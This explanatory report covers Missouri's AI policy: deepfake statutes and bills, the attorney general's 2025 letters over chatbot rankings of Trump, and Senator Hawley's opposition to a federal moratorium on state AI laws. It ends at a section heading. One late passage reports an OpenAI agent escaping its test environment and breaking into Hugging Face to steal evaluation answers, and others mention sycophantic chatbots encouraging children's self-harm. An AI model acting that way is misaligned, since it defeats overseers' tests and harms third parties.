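# Missouri and artificial intelligence: the chatbot bias inquiry, the deepfake bills and Senator Hawley's push for regulation

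## Which Missouri laws cover AI, and what became of the deepfake bills?

Missouri is a Midwestern state of about six million people in which Republicans hold the governorship, the attorney general's office and both chambers of the legislature. Since 2024 the legislature has debated bills on deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. In 2025 the attorney general's office, which enforces state consumer law, invoked that law against chatbot makers. Andrew Bailey ran the office until September 2025, when Catherine Hanaway succeeded him. Josh Hawley, the state's senior US senator, has opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws and proposed federal rules of his own.

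Missouri's legislature, the General Assembly, has a House and a Senate that meet from January to mid-May. A committee hears a bill and often merges it with similar ones into a "committee substitute". The full chamber then amends the text and takes a final vote, and the other chamber repeats the process. If both agree and the governor signs the bill, the law normally takes effect on August 28. A bill still unfinished in mid-May dies, and its sponsor has to start again the next year.

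Federal law limits what Missouri can do. Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a field altogether, as some in Washington want it to do for AI. Section 230, a federal provision enacted in 1996, already overrides state laws that conflict with it. It shields online services from most liability for content that others supply, so it usually protects a site that hosts a deepfake but not the person who posted it.

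### Sexual images: the law in force

Missouri has punished "revenge porn" since 2018, when the General Assembly created section 573.110 of the state statutes through *House Bill No. 1558*. The section makes it a felony to spread an intimate image of an identifiable person in order to harass, threaten or coerce someone. The prosecutor must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant obtained the image in circumstances where a reasonable person would understand that it was to remain private.

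That wording fits a photograph sent in confidence to a former partner, but it fits a fabricated one badly. The section defines "image" broadly enough, as a photograph, recording or "other depiction or portrayal", that a fake might qualify. But someone who feeds a public profile picture into an AI tool has obtained nothing private, because the source photograph was public and the nude did not exist until the tool was used. The section also requires that the person's intimate parts be exposed, and in a fake the exposed body is not that person's. A prosecutor could contest both points, though courts tend to read doubtful criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Senator Mike Henderson drew the same contrast at a hearing in early 2026, saying that AI material, unlike revenge porn, is "actually just completely made up" (*Missouri Lawmakers Consider Limits to AI Identity, Deepfakes*, Government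 Technology).

The gap in Missouri law concerned adults. Children had firmer protection because the state's definition of child pornography already covered computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would mistake for a real minor, as well as pictures altered to show an identifiable minor.

Congress acted first with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on May 19, 2025. It makes knowingly publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime and expressly covers AI-made "digital forgeries". The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, according to Recording Law's legal guide *Missouri Deepfake Laws*. Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It gives victims no right to sue, but the proposed DEFIANCE Act would let them claim $150,000 or more. That bill passed the US Senate in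 January 2026 and was still pending in the House that June.

Missouri then closed the gap with its own law. The Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill Nos. 2273, 1946, 1814 & 2551* (2026), known as HB 2273, is a long act mostly about grooming, trafficking and other sexual offences, but it also creates a new crime, section 573.570, "disclosure of an intimate digital depiction". An intimate digital depiction is a realistic, digitally made or altered sexual image of an identifiable person, so how the defendant obtained the image no longer matters. Governor Mike Kehoe signed the act on April 7, 2026, and Missourinet reported the signing that day in *Gov Kehoe signs three Missouri bills into law* (2026). The Missouri Governor's Office gave the digital-image provisions one line in *Governor Kehoe Signs Three Bills into Law*.

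The prosecutor must prove either that the defendant meant to harass, annoy, threaten or alarm the person or substantially harm their finances or reputation, or that the defendant knew or recklessly ignored that disclosure would cause physical, emotional, reputational or economic harm. Disclosure is a class D felony, which carries up to seven years in prison. Threatening to disclose is a class E felony, which carries up to four. A repeat offence is a class C felony, which carries three to ten years, and so is a depiction likely to facilitate violence or affect a government proceeding, including the running of an election. Labelling the image as fake is not a defence.

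The new section also has gaps. It punishes disclosure and threats, but not making a fake and keeping it on one's own computer. It has no exception for reporting a crime or for matters of public concern, so a defendant who shared an image for a good reason would have to rely on the state-of-mind requirement. It creates no right to sue. HB 2273 also rewrote section 573.110, deleting the rule that the victim be at least 18 and raising the penalty where the image shows a minor. It left the "obtains the image" condition in place. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary, *SS SCS HCS HBs 2273, 1946, 1814 & 2551*, the act's child-trafficking changes and its new statewide council begin on August 28, 2026, the same day that "child sexual abuse material" replaces the term "child pornography".

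### Election deepfakes

Bills on faked campaign material have a longer and less successful history. Ben Baker, a Republican from Neosho, filed the Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2628* in February 2024, two weeks after a robocall in a cloned Joe Biden voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip their primary. The bill defines "synthetic media" as realistic but false images, audio or video of a person. Such media is a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" if its maker depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". It must also either show a real person doing or saying something they did not, or give a reasonable viewer a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original.

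The bill barred anyone from distributing, within 90 days of an election, material that they knew, or should have known, met this description. The ban did not apply if the material carried the label "This video has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". The label had to stay on screen throughout, in type as large as the largest other text. For audio, a speaker had to read it at the start, at the end and at least every two minutes in between. News outlets were exempt if they said that the material was false or that its authenticity was in doubt. Satire and parody were also exempt, as were stations that ran a paid advertisement after checking it in good faith. A candidate shown in the material could ask a court to stop publication. A first offence was a class B misdemeanor, with up to six months in jail. Intent to cause violence made it a class A misdemeanor, and a repeat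 offence within five years was a felony.

At the committee hearing, the League of Women Voters of Missouri, the Missouri Voter Protection Coalition and the consumer group Public Citizen supported the bill. In testimony collected in the Missouri House of Representatives' *Witness Appearance Form* (2024), they stressed the 90-day limit and the parody exemption as protections for free speech. Few opposed the bill. The House committee summary, *HCS HBs 2628 & 2603*, names only ArmorVine as testifying against it in person, and records the objection that it attacked the First Amendment. One written opponent objected more specifically that the text did not distinguish the creator of a deepfake from people who later share it, so cautious people would stop sharing anything.

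The same worry came up on the House floor, according to the Missouri Independent's *Missouri House gives initial approval to bill banning political deepfakes*. Tony Lovasco, a Republican, described a doctored photograph of a colleague beside Nancy Pelosi, with a speech bubble paraphrasing something the colleague had said. The photograph showed a scene that never happened but did not misstate the colleague's position. Baker answered that he did not want to prevent negative ads. In an interview for Missourinet's *Halfway to the finish line* (2024), he conceded that a judge would sometimes have to decide what counts as comedy. Peter Merideth, a Democrat, asked instead why the ban should cover only 90 days.

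On March 27, 2024, the House passed the bill 133 to 5, with 10 members voting present. A Senate committee rewrote and approved it in April. The action history in Open States' *HB 2628* (2024) ends on April 25 and shows no vote of the full Senate. Other bills stalled too, and the Missouri Press Association (2024) judged 2024 "clearly not a successful session" for the leaders of either chamber.

The rewrite, the Missouri General Assembly's *House Bills Nos. 2628 & 2603*, met several of the objections. It limited liability to the "creator" of the media and excluded companies that only supply the technology. The creator had to intend both to injure a reputation and to deceive a voter, where either had been enough before. It exempted online services from liability for other people's content, in line with Section 230. But it also broadened the restrictions by extending the window to eighteen weeks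 and covering false information about where, when or how to vote.

The closest test of whether such a law would survive in court is *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a maker of parody videos challenged a 2024 California law against materially deceptive election content. Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He reasoned that the First Amendment protects even false political speech unless it falls into a narrow category such as defamation, and that the usual remedy for false speech is more speech. He also faulted the label California required, which, like Baker's, had to match the largest text on the screen and could crowd out the message. He struck down a companion law on the duties of large platforms because it conflicted with Section 230.

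Baker's bill was gentler than California's in exempting parody without requiring a label. It was otherwise harsher, since California relied on civil suits and required malice, whereas Missouri would have jailed people who merely "should have known". The original text would probably have failed under the Sacramento court's reasoning. That ruling does not bind courts in Missouri, and a federal judge in Minnesota, which is in the same appellate circuit, refused in January 2025 to block that state's election deepfake law. But she refused because one challenger lacked standing and the other had waited too long, not because the law satisfied the First Amendment. The Senate's addition on voting times and places has stronger legal support, because the US Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures.

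In 2024 Tracy McCreery, a Democrat, reused Baker's election clause in the Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1444*, which also proposed an offence of disclosing intimate digital depictions. The election clause never became law, but the section that Kehoe signed two years later matches the disclosure offence almost exactly in wording and penalties. In 2026 Senator Nick Schroer revived the Senate rewrite as *Senate Bill No. 1183*, adding private lawsuits and civil penalties of up to $5 million for repeat violations.

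Senator Joe Nicola took a different approach in 2025 and again in 2026. The Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1012* would leave AI-made political advertisements legal but require a disclaimer in the advertisement and matching information in the file's metadata. Omitting them would be a misdemeanor for whoever paid for the advertisement. Courts have usually accepted disclosure rules for political advertising more readily than bans, so this part stands a better chance in court. As introduced, the bill also had a much cruder clause that made it a felony to disclose any deepfake of a person, with no requirement of intent and no exception for parody. Government Technology reported that Nicola's bill was the only one of eight AI bills in the Senate to have had a hearing by that point in the session, and members of both parties praised it.

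### The "Taylor Swift Act", from 2024 to HB 1887

Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online in January 2024, and Missouri legislators soon named bills on the subject after her. A House committee approved one that year. The Senate version died without a hearing, according to Missourinet's *Missouri senator Fitzwater revives Taylor Swift Act to fight deepfake misuse* (2026). In 2025 the full House passed a similar bill from Cecelie Williams, a Republican from Dittmer, but it did not become law, and Williams filed again for 2026.

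Seven House Republicans presented deepfake bills to the Emerging Issues Committee at a single hearing, according to KCUR's *A Missouri bill named for Taylor Swift targets deepfakes* (2026). Jeff Farnan's bill capped damages at $10,000, while those of Williams and Wendy Hausman allowed $150,000. David Dolan's gave judges two business days to rule. Melissa Schmidt's required platforms to take images down within 48 hours. Bill Lucas's made it a crime to distribute any deepfake without consent, sexual or not. The sponsors planned to merge the bills, and Wick Thomas, a Democrat on the committee, complained that nobody could ask useful questions before seeing the merged text. A Senate committee approved Travis Fitzwater's companion to the Hausman bill on February 4.

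The merged House bill, HB 1887, kept Hausman as sponsor. It left committee with two sections, one civil and one criminal. The version that passed the House, the Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill Nos. 1887, 2361, 1913, 2862 & 2321*, had seven. The additions included:

- a ban on advertising AI as a therapist or as able to diagnose mental illness, with penalties of $10,000 for a first violation and $20,000 after that;
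- a right to sue anyone who uses AI to put a person into explicit material without written consent;
- the "Megan Meier Act", named after a Missouri teenager who killed herself after online bullying, which would restrict social media accounts for minors and require age checks for every Missouri user.

The House approved all this by 145 votes to 3 on April 20, 2026. In KBIA's *Missouri moves to protect minors from AI deepfakes and require consent* (2026), Hausman said Missouri lagged behind other states. Elizabeth Fuchs, a Democrat, suggested an expiry date so lawmakers would have to revisit the subject.

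Kehoe had signed HB 2273 thirteen days earlier, and an example shows how the two differ. Suppose a man copies a colleague's public profile picture, has an app turn it into a nude, and posts the result in a workplace group chat to humiliate her. Before August 28, 2026, a Missouri prosecutor would have had to read section 573.110 broadly to cover him, or leave the case to federal prosecutors. Under section 573.570 he now faces up to seven years in prison, and up to four if he only threatens to post the picture. His colleague gains little in civil court. The right to $10,000 or actual damages in section 573.110 depends on the offence involving private images, which is hard to apply to fakes, so she would have to rely on general claims such as defamation.

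HB 1887 would have emphasised civil remedies over criminal punishment. Posting the picture would have been a class E felony with a maximum of four years in prison, a milder penalty than under the law already signed. But the woman pictured could have sued the man who posted it for $150,000 without proving any loss, along with punitive damages, legal costs and whatever he had earned from the image. She could have asked to proceed under a pseudonym. He could have used consent as a defence only if she had knowingly and voluntarily signed a written agreement in plain language.

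The bill's text had serious flaws. Its criminal section covered anyone who disclosed "a digital depiction of a depicted individual", and required harmful intent only in a separate clause on intimate images. Read literally, the bill would have made it a felony to share a realistic doctored photograph of two senators shaking hands, which conflicts with the reasoning of the California case. The 48-hour removal duty fell on "information content providers", which the bill defined as those who create or develop content. Section 230 uses the same term for the people who create posts, whom it does not protect, and not for the sites that host them. A platform could therefore have argued that the duty did not apply to it. In February, a witness had warned the House committee of "constitutional exposure and drafting vulnerabilities" in the bill as filed, according to the Missouri House of Representatives'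 *Witness Appearance Form* (2026).

The Senate never debated the bill on its floor. It arrived with less than four weeks of the session left and went to a committee, but PRIA's legislative tracker, *Missouri HB 1887* (2026), marks the committee's April 29 hearing as cancelled. BillTrack50's *MO HB1887* (2026) lists the bill as dead on May 15. The late arrival was probably the main reason it failed, though the contested social media law in the same bill likely hurt its chances too. A narrower bill from Farnan, on AI-made sexual material and consent, passed the House 142–2 and had its Senate hearing the week of April 29. It was still waiting for a committee vote on May 1, according to the Missouri Catholic Conference's *House Bill Banning AI Child Pornography Heard in Senate* (2026).

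Unpassed bills do not carry over, so the civil damages and the removal duty in HB 1887 need a new bill in the session that opens in January 2027. Members could begin filing bills for that session on December 1, 2026.

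## What did Missouri's attorney general accuse chatbot makers of, and would the case hold up?

On July 9, 2025, two months after Missouri's legislative session ended without a deepfake law, Attorney General Andrew Bailey's office wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots ranked Donald Trump. The office suggested that the companies might be violating an existing state law, the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act (MMPA), which bans deception in selling and advertising goods and services. The complaint about Trump rested on a single question that a conservative group had put to six chatbots.

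### One question, six chatbots

The group was MRC Free Speech America, part of the Media Research Center. On June 23, 2025, its researchers asked each chatbot to "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism." Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first. Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer.

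The chatbots often started from the same facts. Four mentioned Trump's "very fine people" remark after the 2017 Charlottesville rally. Gemini counted it against him, while DeepSeek credited him with taking a hard line against extremism afterward. Meta AI marked Trump down for overreach because he had threatened Harvard's tax-exempt status over allegations of antisemitism. It ranked Joe Biden first, although its search results contained nothing directly about his stance.

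The group reported no repeat runs, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a single prompt shows only that a chatbot gave a certain answer once. The group also did not vary the wording or try other subjects, so its test cannot distinguish a general bias against Trump from a judgement about his record on antisemitism. Nor does the test offer evidence of how the companies trained their models. ChatGPT's answer was probably not a fluke, though. When Jewish Telegraphic Agency reporters asked it for the same ranking, it cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal, according to their article *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*.

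Better evidence of political bias came a year later. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published in The Washington Post, tested the models behind several chatbots on more than two dozen policy questions written by academic researchers. Each answer was limited to 30 words. A reporter scored whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both, and the newspaper repeated every question five times to check consistency. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

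The 30-word limit probably exaggerated the slant, since it left little room for a second view, and both OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Still, the results support a general suspicion that many chatbots lean left, though they are weaker evidence that companies design them to. Grok, which Musk promotes as "anti-woke", also gave more purely left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones, and so did Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles. Shared training data would explain that pattern better than a common political plan. Gemini, one of the three chatbots that had ranked Trump last, was the most balanced in the test.

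### The July 9 letters

James Lawson, Bailey's acting chief of staff, signed the letter to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In it the Missouri Attorney General's Office (2025) listed reasons why Trump could not deserve last place: he moved the American embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords, has Jewish relatives and has supported Israel. The office accused technology companies of giving up human fact-checkers only to bring in "Factcheck 2.0" through chatbots. It then made four requests:

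1. Has the company ever had a policy or practice of designing its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, including by selecting inputs for reasons other than accuracy?
2. Does it have reason to believe that its algorithms do so in practice?
3. Provide all documents on using the AI system to ban, demote, suppress or otherwise obscure any input so as to produce a "deliberately curated response".
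4. Provide all documents and communications on the reasoning, training data, weighting or design that led the chatbot to rank Trump unfavourably, including any decision to put "certain narratives" about the nation's founding ahead of historical facts.

The Verge's *A Republican state attorney general is formally investigating why AI chatbots don't* pointed out that the third request could cover almost every document about how a company built its model, because developers filter and weight data throughout training. The fourth request's reference to the nation's founding came from a separate complaint about Gemini, for which the office's press release gave no examples. Google had faced similar pressure in February 2024, when the Montana Attorney General's Office (2024) invoked that state's consumer law in a letter about Gemini.

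The office asked for "voluntary compliance" and for answers at the company's earliest convenience. It asked companies to get in touch if they expected to need more than 30 days. JTA reported a deadline of July 23, but the Microsoft letter set no such date and threatened no penalty for not responding. Singer, Chun and colleagues at the law firm Kelley Drye also read the letters as voluntary requests in *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* (2025).

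On June 27, twelve days before the chatbot inquiry, Bailey issued a civil investigative demand to Google and Meta over claims that they suppressed content about firearms. Such a demand compels a company to hand over documents, according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta* (2025), and the office can ask a court to enforce it. Bailey relied on the same consumer law in the chatbot inquiry but didn't issue a civil investigative demand, so the companies were free to ignore him.

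In its letter to Microsoft, the office also wrongly told Nadella that Copilot was one of three chatbots that had rated Trump "dead last", and its fourth request asked the company to explain that ranking. According to the test the office cited, Copilot had refused to rank anyone. In its press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the office accused Copilot of giving a misleading answer but named only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having put Trump last.

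### Would a consumer protection case succeed?

To win under the MMPA, the office would have to show that a company deceived people in connection with selling or advertising its chatbot. Its best argument would start with the companies' own claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default version "as neutral as possible". In 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that ChatGPT was "objective by default", and a Google spokesperson said that Gemini does not favour any ideology. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. If OpenAI sold ChatGPT as objective while its own tests showed a slant, an attorney general would have good reason to ask for those tests, and the second request comes close to asking for them.

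The attorney general's office did not start building that case in its letter to Microsoft. The letter quoted no advertisement, and none of its four requests was for marketing material or evidence of what customers believed. The office wrote that the public is "supposed to believe" that chatbots simply find facts and report them without bias, but this was its own wording, not a company's slogan. Altman had promised only to try, and added that "neutral" means different things to different people. The two spokespeople spoke to a reporter almost a year after the letters. A case over specific promises would have the best chance against OpenAI and a much weaker one against Google, given Gemini's results.

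The rankings are a poor basis for a deception claim because whether Trump was the worst recent president on antisemitism depends on what one counts, unlike whether he moved the embassy. MRC Free Speech America pointed out that the Anti-Defamation League counted 2,026 antisemitic incidents in 2020 and 9,354 in 2024, under Biden. Someone who judges presidents by those figures or by support for Israel will favour Trump, but someone who judges them by their own remarks may not. In *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2025) argued that no judge would find an objective answer to such a question. The office could have challenged a false statement underlying one of the rankings, but its letter to Microsoft identified none.

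The letter also hinted that a company could lose the "safe harbor" that federal law gives to "neutral publishers" if its chatbot gave biased answers. This referred to Section 230, which does not require neutrality. Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's answers, because the company's own system writes them, but that would be true even if the answers were perfectly balanced. Brown added that losing the protection would not make an answer illegal. The state would still have to name a law that the answer broke.

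The First Amendment is the largest obstacle. The letters are an example of jawboning, which is government pressure on private companies, short of a formal order, to change what speech they carry or produce. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator of pressuring insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech for them, and it let the NRA's suit proceed. To tell coercion from persuasion, courts consider the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

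By those measures, the July letters look coercive in some ways and mild in others. Bailey could investigate and sue the companies, and his office named the law it might use and raised the possibility that they would lose a federal immunity. But the office asked for voluntary answers and did not tell anyone to change a chatbot's output. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, thought the threat was decisive. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, she accepted that Bailey may enforce consumer law but said he may not use the threat of an investigation to change how products "speak about or rank President Trump". Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous".

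The attorney general's office could reply that a chatbot's output is not the company's speech. Courts have not settled that question. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech. The argument is still risky for Missouri, because Bailey objected to the political content of the answers, and users have their own right to receive political opinions.

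Bailey had already lost a similar fight. In 2023 the liberal watchdog Media Matters reported that advertisements for major brands were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, Musk's social network. Bailey opened an investigation on the theory that the group had defrauded Missouri donors, and in March 2024 he sued for its documents, again under the MMPA (Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bailey Files Suit Against Media Matters for Refusal to Cooperate*, 2024). Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, then ordered him to stop (MediaPost, *Federal Judge Blocks Missouri Investigation Of Media Matters*). In a passage that Media Matters quoted, the court called Bailey's public statements "direct evidence of retaliatory intent". Bailey dropped the investigation in February 2025, and his office told the court that it had found no evidence of a violation of Missouri law (MediaPost,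 *Missouri AG Drops Investigation Of Media Matters*).

A judge could draw the same inference from the chatbot press release, in which Bailey promised to fight a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". But the companies would have had a harder time getting to court than Media Matters, which faced a demand that the state could enforce. A company suing over a voluntary letter would first have to show that the letter had harmed it. Douek doubted that Bailey needed to win in court. Internal emails could embarrass the companies, and their executives might rather appease an official than fight him.

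### *Missouri v. Biden* and the missing letter to xAI

Missouri had spent three years arguing that government pressure on technology companies violates the First Amendment. In 2022 the state and Louisiana sued the Biden administration, alleging that federal officials had coerced social media companies into removing posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. A federal judge in Louisiana sided with the states in 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue. Kazaryan and Haek, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, accused Bailey of attempting the kind of pressure condemned in his own complaint.

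Bailey's office saw no contradiction and cited the lawsuit in its letter to Microsoft as the reason for its concern. It could point to real differences, since the states accused Biden's officials of getting other people's posts removed, while Missouri publicly asked companies about their own products. But the similarities became harder to dismiss in March 2026, when the Trump administration settled the case. In the office's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, Bailey's successor, Catherine Hanaway, said that "Missouri will not allow politicians to police speech." Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, told the Daily Signal's O'Neil (2026) that the threat to companies' Section 230 immunity had been enough to make them agents of the government. Bailey's office had raised the possible loss of the same immunity in its letter to Microsoft.

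The settlement, a court-approved agreement called a consent decree, binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency, according to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. It does not restrict Missouri. Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reported that the decree lasts ten years and protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states. It covers five social media platforms and no chatbots.

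Critics also asked why xAI received no letter. The simplest explanation is that Grok had ranked Trump first, so Bailey had nothing to object to. DeepSeek's maker received no letter either. Leaving out xAI fits a campaign about Trump's ranking better than one about antisemitism or deceptive chatbots. Platformer noted that Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" the week the letters were sent. Bailey had also shown sympathy for Musk's business before. In *Attorney General Bailey Notifies Media Matters of Pending Investigation* (Missouri Attorney General's Office, 2023), he called X "the last platform dedicated to free speech in America". The office does not appear to have publicly explained why it left out xAI.

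### What followed

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or did not answer when Platformer asked about the letters. There is no public record of a reply from any of the four companies, though they may have answered privately. There is also no public record of an enforceable demand over the rankings or of a lawsuit. The letters had little visible effect on ChatGPT, whose underlying model still leaned left in the Post's test almost a year later.

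The chatbot inquiry looks dormant, and Hanaway appears to have said nothing about it in public. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) listed the Google and Meta firearms investigation among the year's notable cases but left out the chatbot letters. Her first-anniversary statement, *General Hanaway Reflects On First Year As Attorney General*, mentioned agreements with "Big Tech" but did not mention AI. One agreement was a settlement over Instagram's effects on young users, which the office says will bring Missouri between $100 million and $150 million.

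Her own record on AI consists mainly of joining other states' efforts. KBIA's *Increased artificial intelligence usage prompts lawmakers to push for regulation* (2025) reported that she talked about using AI to make the office more efficient when Governor Mike Kehoe named her to the post. Missouri signed both of the large child-safety letters that attorneys general sent to chatbot makers that year. Bailey signed the first, in which the Attorneys General of 44 jurisdictions (2025) warned thirteen addressees on August 25 that they would answer for it if they knowingly harmed children. That letter responded to internal Meta documents that had allowed the company's chatbots to flirt with children.

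Hanaway signed the second letter, dated December 9. In it, state attorneys general (2025) from both parties objected to "sycophantic" outputs, which flatter users or feed their delusions, and to conversations in which chatbots encouraged children to harm themselves or keep secrets from their parents. They asked for commitments by January 16, 2026 to sixteen changes, including independent audits and permanent on-screen warnings. Another was public reporting on areas where models could show bias, which is the closest Hanaway has come to Bailey's subject. This time, xAI was among the recipients.

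In August 2026 Hanaway joined fourteen other attorneys general in a sharper letter to OpenAI. During a security test the month before, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to its own evaluation. The states, led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could run them safely. They said the company might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). There is no record of Missouri doing the same.

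Eight other states have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reported that Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits in October 2026 accusing the company of harming children and violating consumer fraud laws, and that Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana were also suing. No Missouri suit against OpenAI had come to light by early December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of states had requested information from the company. Hanaway may be part of that group, but its members' names have not emerged.

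## Why did Senator Hawley oppose a federal ban on state AI laws?

Missouri's deepfake bills and its attorney general's chatbot inquiry both relied on the state's power to make and enforce its own rules. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to suspend much of that power with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Josh Hawley opposed the moratorium because it would have stopped states from restraining AI companies when Congress had passed few restraints of its own.

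### How the moratorium changed

The House put the moratorium in President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which it passed 215 to 214. The moratorium covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025). It exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy and laws that apply whether or not AI is involved. It included no federal rules to replace the laws it would block.

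Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, while a budget bill passed under a procedure called reconciliation needs only a simple majority. However, the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions in these bills that are not mainly about spending or revenue. The House therefore paired its ban with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its systems with AI, and supporters argued that state rules could interfere with that work. Many senators doubted that the ban was linked closely enough to the spending.

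Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, replaced the ban with a condition on federal money. His version, released on June 5, offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through the BEAD broadband program, and states that wanted a share would have to pause their AI rules. On June 22 the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules, found that this version met the Byrd rule, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025). The ruling meant the provision could pass by a simple majority, but it did not settle how much money a state would lose by refusing to pause its rules.

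BEAD had received more than $42 billion in 2021. MultiState reported that Cruz's first text put all of it at risk and that his revision limited the condition to the new $500 million, but Democrats argued that the wording still applied to the whole fund. The parliamentarian asked the committee to clarify the wording. A state could easily have given up its share of the $500 million, about $10 million on average, but Missouri's allocation from the larger fund was about $1.7 billion.

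In the last weekend of June, Cruz agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the measure. It cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. But to be exempt, a law also could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out. A law that stops a company from cloning singers' voices burdens that company by design, so a state would have had to defend each such law in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that this litigation could create a new patchwork of rules (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

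### Hawley's reasons

Hawley opposed the provision as soon as it reached the Senate. "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that," he said in NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*, adding that he had thought Republicans "were the party of individual rights". He suggested that people should be able to protect their personal information, and artists their songs and writing. In June he called the measure "extremely broadly written" (Whitford and Hughes, 2025, *US senators criticize state AI law moratorium as negotiations continue*). He also cited AI's effect on jobs, according to *GOP squares off over AI ban*, an article from The Hill reposted by QOSHE.

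His complaint about the ban's breadth was well founded. MultiState expected the House text to block rules on driverless cars, facial recognition, rent-setting software and insurers' use of AI. He was also right about artists, since the ban would probably have blocked laws against unauthorised digital replicas. He overstated the danger to personal information, because general privacy laws would have remained in force, though without their AI-specific parts, such as a right to opt out of automated profiling. His argument about jobs was the weakest, because the employment laws that MultiState listed as threatened dealt with discrimination and would not have prevented layoffs.

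Child safety became Hawley's main theme only after the moratorium had failed. In September 2025 he held a hearing at which parents described how chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. He said in Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) that those conversations convinced him "to my core" that Congress had to act. The House text had no exception for AI-specific child-safety laws, so the child-safety argument would also have counted against it in May.

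Hawley's distrust of large technology companies underlies these objections. In his op-ed *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) wrote that the companies would not change unless the law forced them to, and that the basic question was "who gets to set the rules". He gave the example of Festus, Missouri, where voters removed every incumbent up for re-election after the city council approved a $6 billion data centre. The example shows how strongly some Missourians want a say over AI projects, but it is a poor argument against the moratorium, which would have left ordinary zoning decisions largely alone.

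Hawley has also cited states' rights, according to Built In's *Trump's Bid to Wipe Out State AI Laws Could Impact Your Job*. Unlike Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who said "Let the states experiment", Hawley does not defend state control for its own sake. He wants strict federal rules, and a federal law with strong protections would answer most of his objections even if it displaced state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have displaced those laws without replacing them.

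### The 99–1 vote

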